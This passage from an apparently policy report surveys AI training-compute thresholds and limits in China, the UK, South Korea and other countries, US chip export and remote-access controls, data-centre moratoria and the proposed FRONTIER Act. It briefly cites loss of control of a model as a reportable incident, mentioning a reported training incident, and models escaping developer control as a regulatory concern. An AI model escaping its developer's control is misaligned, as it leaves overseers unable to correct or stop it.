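In March 2026, the ministry set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to look for improvements to the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them. The government shows no interest in using the review to slow AI development. In September, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea was in no position to slow down, as reported by 이 (2026), in *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임'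 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"*.

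## China, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries without a training threshold

No country outside the EU, the United States and South Korea is known to have a training-compute threshold in force as of early December 2026. China still exercises considerable control over AI models by requiring companies to go through a state review before they offer most chatbots to the public. The United Kingdom has no law on large models, but its Parliament has passed a law that makes it an offence to create a model of any size for producing child sexual abuse images.

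### China's review of public services

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company counts as a provider if it runs its own app or gives others access to its model through a programming interface.

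Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase refers to services that can influence what large numbers of people think or do, which includes almost any general chatbot. The requirement does not depend on training compute, so a chatbot trained with 10^22 operations goes through the same procedure as one trained with 10^27.

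The article doesn't mention approval, so it reads like a notification rule. In practice, Chinese regulators examine the service and can hold up the filing, so companies treat a completed filing as a licence to launch. That is close to prior approval for deployment, which neither the EU nor any of the three American states requires.

The review is mainly about content and data. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an English copy of the technical document for the assessment, covers the safety of the training data, the model and the provider's protective measures. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect intellectual property and personal information. They don't address whether a model could carry out a cyberattack unaided or escape its developer's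 control.

Some of the duties concern training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, and to take effective steps to make the data accurate and diverse. These rules can keep particular material out of a training run, but they don't limit how long a provider may train on lawful material. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities.

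Officials can inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its training data, its models and how its algorithms work. Most of the penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A company can keep training a model after officials suspend the chatbot that uses it.

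### A model that stays inside the company

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company in Hangzhou could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold, and let only its own engineers use it, to write software and run experiments for the next model. The Measures would not require an assessment, a filing or a safety plan. A Californian company with the same model and more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

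A Chinese company's duties begin when it opens a model to the public. Officials may then ask about training done long before, so a company that expects to release a model has good reason to choose its data carefully and keep records from the start.

A model offered only to other businesses is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that a contract with ten banks isn't a service to the public. But if the banks offer the model to their customers, someone is serving the public, and the Chinese central government counts providing access through a programming interface as providing a service.

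The Chinese government could probably stop a domestic training run without a legal training threshold, using its broad national-security laws or its informal influence over companies. Such a decision would apply to one company, and other developers couldn't predict it from a published rule. Separately, US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

### Research ethics and the Cybersecurity Law

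China's research ethics rules reach further into development. General measures in force since December 2023 require institutions to submit ethically sensitive research to an ethics committee before starting it. Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. These include projects to develop algorithm models that can mobilise public opinion, or highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

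A committee can withhold approval, so this is a form of prior approval for research that could in principle apply to a training run. It is a weak check on a large AI company because the committee usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the work. The list of projects also has no compute threshold.

The government has since drafted separate ethics measures for AI. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, they would apply to scientific and technological work on AI in China that may pose ethical risks to areas such as human health, human dignity or the environment. Geopolitechs adds that organisations would have to register on a national platform and report their activities regularly, and would face penalties for violations. The blog b2fxxx (2026) carries a machine translation of a text released on 2 April 2026, but it isn't clear whether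 that text is final. A committee could decide that training a very powerful model poses an ethical risk and review the run before it begins, so review would depend on the committee's judgment rather than on a set number of operations.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article puts no new duty on developers, and its provision on computing infrastructure is meant to expand capacity.

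China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, treats loss of control as one of the risks of advanced AI. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't set a level of compute or capability at which a developer must stop training.

### Two scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law

Two groups of Chinese scholars have published unofficial drafts of a general AI law. Both drafts would cover AI development as well as services offered to the public. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the earlier one, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote the other, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

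| | Academy draft, August 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the strictest rules cover | Products and services on a "negative list" that the regulator writes | "Critical AI", which includes some large foundation models |
| Before development starts | The developer needs a permit | No permit, unless another law requires one |
| Later duties | A new permit if technical improvements or new uses change the risks | Registration by the provider, and a risk assessment at least once a year |
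| Strongest powers | Suspending or revoking the permit | Seizing equipment used for illegal development |
| Compute figure | None | None |

The academy's draft would require a permit before anyone could research or develop a product on its negative list. The regulator would choose what to list by weighing a product's importance to the economy and society against the harm that could result if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole it. The regulator could therefore list frontier models by name, ability or compute.

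An applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The regulator would have 10 working days for an initial check of the application documents and 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension, so the review could take about ten weeks. That is more than twice the 29 days needed for a training run of 10^26 operations on the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier.

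The later draft is milder, but its definition of critical AI includes foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameter count and "scale of use". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie closer scrutiny to training compute, and describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard. Zhang and colleagues do not specify a compute figure, so their draft could not work as a compute threshold until a regulator set the number.

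The "scale of use" criterion also weakens the definition. If a model has to reach all three levels, a very large model that its developer never releases would probably not qualify, because it has no outside users. The provider of a qualifying model would have seven working days to register after an official notice, and the authorities would have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. The procedure would not require the developer to stop training in the meantime.

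Officials could stop a training run by seizing equipment, since the seizure power covers machines used for illegal development and the draft regulates development. They would need evidence and approval from within their department. But training a large model would not in itself be illegal, so they would need some other violation to justify the seizure.

It is hard to say how much either draft will influence an eventual law. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* notes that Chinese legislators have relied on such expert drafts to varying degrees. The academy's group released a revised version of its draft in April 2024. In June 2025, Geopolitechs reported that several deputies of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had proposed enacting an AI law. China does not appear to have passed one since.

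### The United Kingdom without a frontier AI bill

The UK has no general AI statute, and existing laws, such as those on data protection, competition and equality, apply to AI as they do to other technology. In January 2026, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under that approach, a hospital or bank is responsible for how it uses a model, and the developer needs no permission to train one. The government's AI Security Institute studies the security risks of frontier models but has no legal power to stop their development.

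When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to the institute's work and a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 doesn't list a frontier AI bill either.

The next day, the MP Alex Sobel was due to present an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the right approach but was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. Without government support, the bill is unlikely to become law. It is still notable because it would restrict what companies do before release, which current British policy does not.

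On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (2026). Its inquiry, described in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, had examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights when people develop and use AI. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government does not appear to have announced a frontier AI bill since.

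### The UK offence of making an abuse-image generator

The UK has gone further than any of the laws on large models in one narrow area, the creation of child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition covers a model's parameters as well as the software that runs them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

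The offence is complete once someone has made or adapted the model, even if nobody ever uses it to produce an image. The EU's new prohibition on AI systems that generate such material applies at a later stage, when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. The British law therefore bans creating a model, but based on its purpose rather than its size.

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), offenders take ready-made image models and train them further, for example on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. This can take very little compute. Three hours of fine-tuning on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second takes about 4.3 × 10^18 operations, less than a twenty-millionth of 10^26 operations.

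The words "for use for" should protect developers of general image models. A company that trains a model to draw anything did not make it for use in creating abuse images, even if some users misuse it. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose. A court would follow the statute if it differed from the factsheet, but here the two are consistent.

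The defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence agencies, and the online safety work of the regulator Ofcom. A person who was sent a generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time has a defence to possession. A person who didn't know or suspect what it was has a defence to possession and supply, but not to making. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. The law applies to acts abroad by British nationals and UK-incorporated companies, so a British company could not avoid it by training the model in another country.

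The offence may not yet be in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it requires the Secretary of State to bring section 72 into force by regulations. The first regulations brought only certain provisions into force, on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the Act's official text still marked section 72 as prospective, along with the matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, which depend on decisions by the authorities there. The Act also creates a second offence, aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images, which applies to both individuals and companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

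A legislature could create a similar offence for making models to design biological weapons, without needing a compute threshold. The offence would cover a group that trains a specialised model for that purpose. It would be of little use against a frontier developer, because a general-purpose model might acquire the same ability from training for ordinary scientific work, and a prosecutor could not show that the company made it to design weapons.

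### Japan, Canada, India and Brazil

At the end of 2025, none of these four countries had a known compute threshold in its law. Any of them could have adopted one since.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage research and adoption. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, advise companies and ask for their cooperation. The Act imposes no fines and sets no conditions for starting a training run.

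Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system, or stop making it available, if the system posed a serious risk of imminent harm. This suspension power would have applied to use and supply, so a company could have continued training. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after protests from the industry. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and do not recommend a separate AI statute for now.

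Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not passed it by the end of 2025. The Senate's text forbids developing or using systems for certain purposes, including producing child sexual abuse material. That part resembles the British offence. For other systems, the bill relies mostly on risk assessments.

### Newer statutes in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

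Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan also passed AI laws in the last weeks of 2025, none of which is known to contain a compute threshold. Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Kazakhstan's, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits systems of any size that have certain functions, such as manipulating people without their awareness. Taiwan's basic act mostly sets out principles and requires ministries to develop rules for their own fields.

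However, the lack of a threshold in a country's statute is only weak evidence that the country has none. South Korea set its threshold of 10^26 operations in a presidential decree rather than in the Act. Vietnam's government also sets the details of its laws by decree, Taiwan's ministries are still writing their rules, and China could put a threshold in a technical standard or an unpublished instruction to companies. It is therefore less certain that these countries have no limit on training than that the EU and the three American states have none, and less certain still for smaller countries whose rules have not been translated.

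## Limits on chips, rented computing and data centres

A government can restrict AI training without regulating it directly, by controlling the chips and buildings that a large training run needs. Under US export controls, Chinese companies need American permission to buy advanced chips or to rent large numbers of them abroad. The controls do not limit the size of the models that American companies train at home. Limits on new data centres would affect American companies too, but they would slow the growth of total computing power without forbidding any particular run.

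### How chip licensing works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A company may not ship a covered chip until the bureau grants a licence. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, destination, recipient and intended use.

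The bureau measures performance mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have a TPP of about 16,000. Like FLOP/s, TPP measures speed, so a limit on TPP doesn't cap the size of a training run.

In October 2023 the bureau added a second test, based on a chip's performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials would approve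 applications for Saudi Arabia unless they found a reason to refuse, but reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the only export control to use a training-compute threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It also required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

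The bureau expected developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. It wanted those clusters built where the risk of theft or diversion was low, and it wanted copies of the most advanced American models stored abroad only under strict security. It accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters in other countries.

The 10^26 threshold therefore restricted where a finished model could be sent. A company could have trained a model with 10^27 operations in Texas and used it there without a licence, but it would have needed one to copy the unpublished weights to a server abroad, unless an exception applied.

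Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when Commerce formally rescinded it and deleted the export category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No export rule now refers to the amount of compute used to train a model.

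### Approved sales to China

The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. The bureau now reviews chip exports from the United States to China case by case if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

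The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised users from renting the chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

The 50% limit comes closest to a ceiling on computing power, but it applies to China's whole supply of one product. If American customers had received a million chips of one model, exporters could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit doesn't restrict how many of those a single buyer may use together, or for how long.

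In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, although both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Tencent ran 150,000 chips as one cluster, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would pass 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

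None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. The records show what American officials were willing to permit, but they are poor evidence of which chips Chinese developers have. They also show how much depends on official discretion. Under almost the same controls, a Chinese company could be unable to train a frontier model one year and be allowed to buy more than enough chips to do so the next.

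### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing power to customers in China.

On 16 November 2026 Commerce released a rule to restrict this trade. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it has applied since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of these countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran.

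Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 chips would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A developer could rent that many chips for experiments or to train a small model, but training a frontier model on them would take too long to be useful.

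The 12 million TPP threshold can be reached at one site or across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one. A Chinese developer that rents 700 chips in each of ten separate data centres stays below the threshold at every site and can run ten small jobs. If it connects the sites to train one model on all 7,000 chips, they are linked and the supplier needs a licence. The threshold is aimed at large pooled runs, although it also applies to a data centre that rents out the same number of chips for running finished models.

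A Chinese company cannot easily avoid the rule by hiring someone else to do the training. According to Holland & Knight, the restriction also applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company or provides one to it. It would cover a Singaporean firm that rented 5,000 chips to train a model under contract for a developer in Beijing. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

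A supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the centre cannot or will not answer, Commerce presumes the supplier knew about the prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that begins renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs authorisation for the change of use. One that was already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, or by 17 February 2027.

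### Doubts about the department's authority

Commerce may lack the legal power to impose part of this rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

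The rule's requirements for new shipments are easier to defend, since export law has long allowed officials to make a licence depend on how the recipient will use the goods. Commerce has a weaker case for requiring a foreign data centre to get a licence when it already owns its chips and accepts a new customer, because no chips move and Commerce has to treat the change of use as a transfer.

Commerce also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. On its reading, the 2023 rules required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review article questions this reading, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. If Commerce is right, renting 700 of a data centre's 1,000 chips may require a licence,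 even though 700 is below the new threshold.

### Who can still train a very large model

The November rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them, because Commerce sees a high risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends Commerce monthly reports.

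The table below applies these rules to companies that each want enough chips for a run of 10^27 operations. The American, French and Malaysian companies have no customers from restricted countries.

| Company and location of the chips | Does the supplier need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| American company, in the United States | No. There is no export. |
| American company, in Malaysia | No, if the supplier files the monthly reports. |
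| French company, in France | No. |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026. |
| Chinese company, renting in France | Yes. Commerce decides case by case. |
| Chinese company, buying H200s for use in China | Yes. Commerce decides case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. |
| Chinese company, buying more powerful chips for use in China | Yes, and Commerce presumes that it should refuse. |

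The training run is the same size in every row, but the answer depends on the company's nationality, the location of the chips and, for rented computing, the data centre's customer. For a Chinese developer, repeated refusals could have much the same effect as a training cap imposed by a foreign government. The controls may even make large runs easier for an American developer, since chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers.

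The licence requirement also does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. And the controls do not make training itself an offence, so a developer in Shanghai that lawfully bought chips before the restrictions can use all of them to train one model.

Enforcement depends on tracing chips through intermediaries. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

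Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would resemble the reports on computing clusters that Biden's executive order required.

### Chip provisions in the defence bill

Members of Congress from both parties want to put stricter chip controls into the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill. Congress passes it every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, but by 1 December lawmakers were still circulating drafts.

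Of the four bills that supplied language for these drafts, the AI OVERWATCH Act would change the position of Chinese developers most. Its updated version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Commerce Department can now loosen its policy by amending a regulation, as it did for the H200 in January, but it could not waive a statutory ban unless Congress had allowed it to. The ban would also settle much of the argument about whether the department has authority over rented computing.

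The Chip Security Act would require chips to have security mechanisms intended to reveal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for mechanisms it considers untested and possibly infeasible. The association represents the companies that would have to build them, but its technical objection is serious if the law set a deadline before anyone had shown that the mechanisms work. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The purpose of tracking in these bills is to keep chips away from China, though similar tracking could one day help to verify a treaty on training.

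The other two are the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. Nothing reported about any of the four suggests a limit on what an American company may train in the United States.

### Local votes and the Texas grid pause

American developers are more exposed to restrictions on data centres. People support these restrictions mainly because of electricity prices, water use and noise, but also because of fear of AI itself, and support has grown. In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

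Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed over 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in those elections. Other reports put the number at about 33. There seems to be no authoritative list to settle the difference, which may come from what each count includes. A vote to withdraw a tax break, for example, restricts data centres in a much weaker sense than a vote to ban their construction.

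Even the higher figure would not amount to a national limit, because each local measure applies only within one city or county. A company that loses a vote can look for a site elsewhere, with some delay. Finding one becomes harder as more places adopt such measures, especially since a large data centre also needs land, water and a strong electricity connection.

Texas paused approvals for grid connections in August 2026. It is unclear whether the pause was still in effect in early December. Such a pause can delay a data centre, even one that local residents welcome, unless the company generates its own power. It does not affect training in data centres that are already connected.

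Most of the federal bills on data centres concern costs and disclosure, and none of those described here would stop construction. One would make data centres pay in full for the energy and infrastructure they need, and another would make tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency standards. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause.

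### Senator Sanders's moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes further laws. It would also stop projects already under construction, because no work could "commence or proceed".

The bill would count a site as an AI data centre if someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site would also count if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on its hardware. Officials could use this second test to identify a likely AI data centre from its design, before anyone has used it.

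Twenty megawatts is small for a frontier developer but enough to train a large model. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 20 megawatts can power some 14,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in nearly seven months. But a developer could not rely on staying just below 20 megawatts, because training such a model would probably count as developing AI at scale under the first test.

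The moratorium would end only when Congress had both expressly terminated it and passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains of AI with workers, prevent data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let affected communities reject a data centre. The approval requirement would be a strict rule on deployment, but the bill does not require one on training. Its findings quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but its operative sections contain no such pause. Sanders pursued that aim in a separate bill on superintelligence in September.

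The bill also aims to stop companies from avoiding a domestic moratorium by building abroad. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit the export of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. At present probably no country has laws on all the subjects listed, so the ban would initially cover almost the whole world, including US allies. There is no exemption for American companies operating abroad. Current export controls treat Japan very differently from China, but S. 4214 would ban these exports to both until they passed the required laws.

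The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders or another member could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. If it passed, President Trump could veto it.

### Why a limit on sites is not a limit on a run

A moratorium on new data centres slows growth in the industry's total supply of chips, but each developer can still decide how long to train a model and what share of the existing chips to use.

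A moratorium would not affect the 100,000-chip cluster used as an example throughout if it were already running. The cluster could still complete a run of 10^27 operations in about nine and a half months. A run of 10^28 would take almost eight years, and better methods would probably have made the model obsolete by then. A lasting moratorium would therefore make some runs too slow to be worthwhile. Which runs were too slow would depend on how long the developer was willing to wait and on the size of its largest cluster when the law took effect.

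A developer could also move chips from serving customers to training, or rent chips from other companies. Suppose four companies each have 100,000 chips. If one of them rents the other three companies' chips and manages to link all 400,000, it can complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 72 days, without anyone building new chips or data centres. The industry's total computing power would not change, but the largest possible run in a given time would be four times as large.

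Replacing old chips with faster ones in the same building would raise the limit further, if the law permits it. S. 4214 forbids "upgrading" but does not specify whether installing new chips counts. A company would argue that the word refers to the building and its power supply, and that replacing worn-out hardware is maintenance. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, which favours the stricter reading that new chips are an upgrade. On that reading, a moratorium would slow the growth of compute much more sharply, since developers could not install newer chips to get more computation from the same sites.

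A moratorium would take time to have an effect, because existing data centres would keep running, and it would hurt companies with few chips more than those that already have many. It would also give officials little information about individual training runs. S. 4214 requires the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's electricity and water use, emissions, noise, jobs and finances. The reports need not include the number of chips or the compute used to train any model, so the department could not tell from them whether a data centre had spent the quarter on one enormous run or thousands of small ones.

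## Bills in the US Congress that would suspend or pause training

Two bills in Congress deal with training itself rather than with the chips and buildings it needs. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a particular model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reportedly impose a temporary cap by stopping all training at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

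### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines a frontier model much as the three state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. The company's further duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

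| Developer | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

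A company faces heavier duties only if it meets both parts of a financial test. A start-up that had spent $4 billion on AI but earned only $30 million would have the lightest duties, however large its model.

The fines are stricter than in the states. They apply to every frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large developer that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order it to comply. None of the three state laws clearly provides for counting violations by the day or for such court orders.

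The bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks that companies write. The subjects listed in the bill don't include the conditions for halting a training run, though the Under Secretary might be able to add them.

Loss of control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California. It would therefore have been harder for OpenAI to argue that its training incident of 20 September was not reportable, if the model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations.

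### Audits and licensed assessors

The yearly audit of a large developer would resemble the one in Illinois and check whether the company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, the bill would also require the outside organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if, for example, models that an organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. Each organisation would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation another seven to say whether it considers that response adequate.

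Under the bill, safeguards are "adequate" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model expected to bring large medical advances could therefore pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The bill gives no method for weighing a potential cure against the risk of a mass killing, so much would depend on the methods the department approved for each assessor.

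An assessor could recommend changes but not order a halt. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### A compute threshold that officials can only raise

The Under Secretary would review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation. The bill gives no power to lower it, even though the criteria the Under Secretary is to consider include improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

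According to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold. If one of them proved dangerous, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it under this bill, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it without an amendment from Congress. Anyone who prefers a threshold of 10^25, as McCandlish does, would therefore need to persuade Congress before it enacts the higher number.

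### The emergency order

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

The power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be near, but the harm can be further off. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might already present such a risk.

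The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it. The order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the company.

Suppose that happened on 1 March. The company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary made a full written finding and issued a final order before then. A final order issued on 10 April would last 90 days, until 9 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the current facts. There is no limit on the number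 of renewals.

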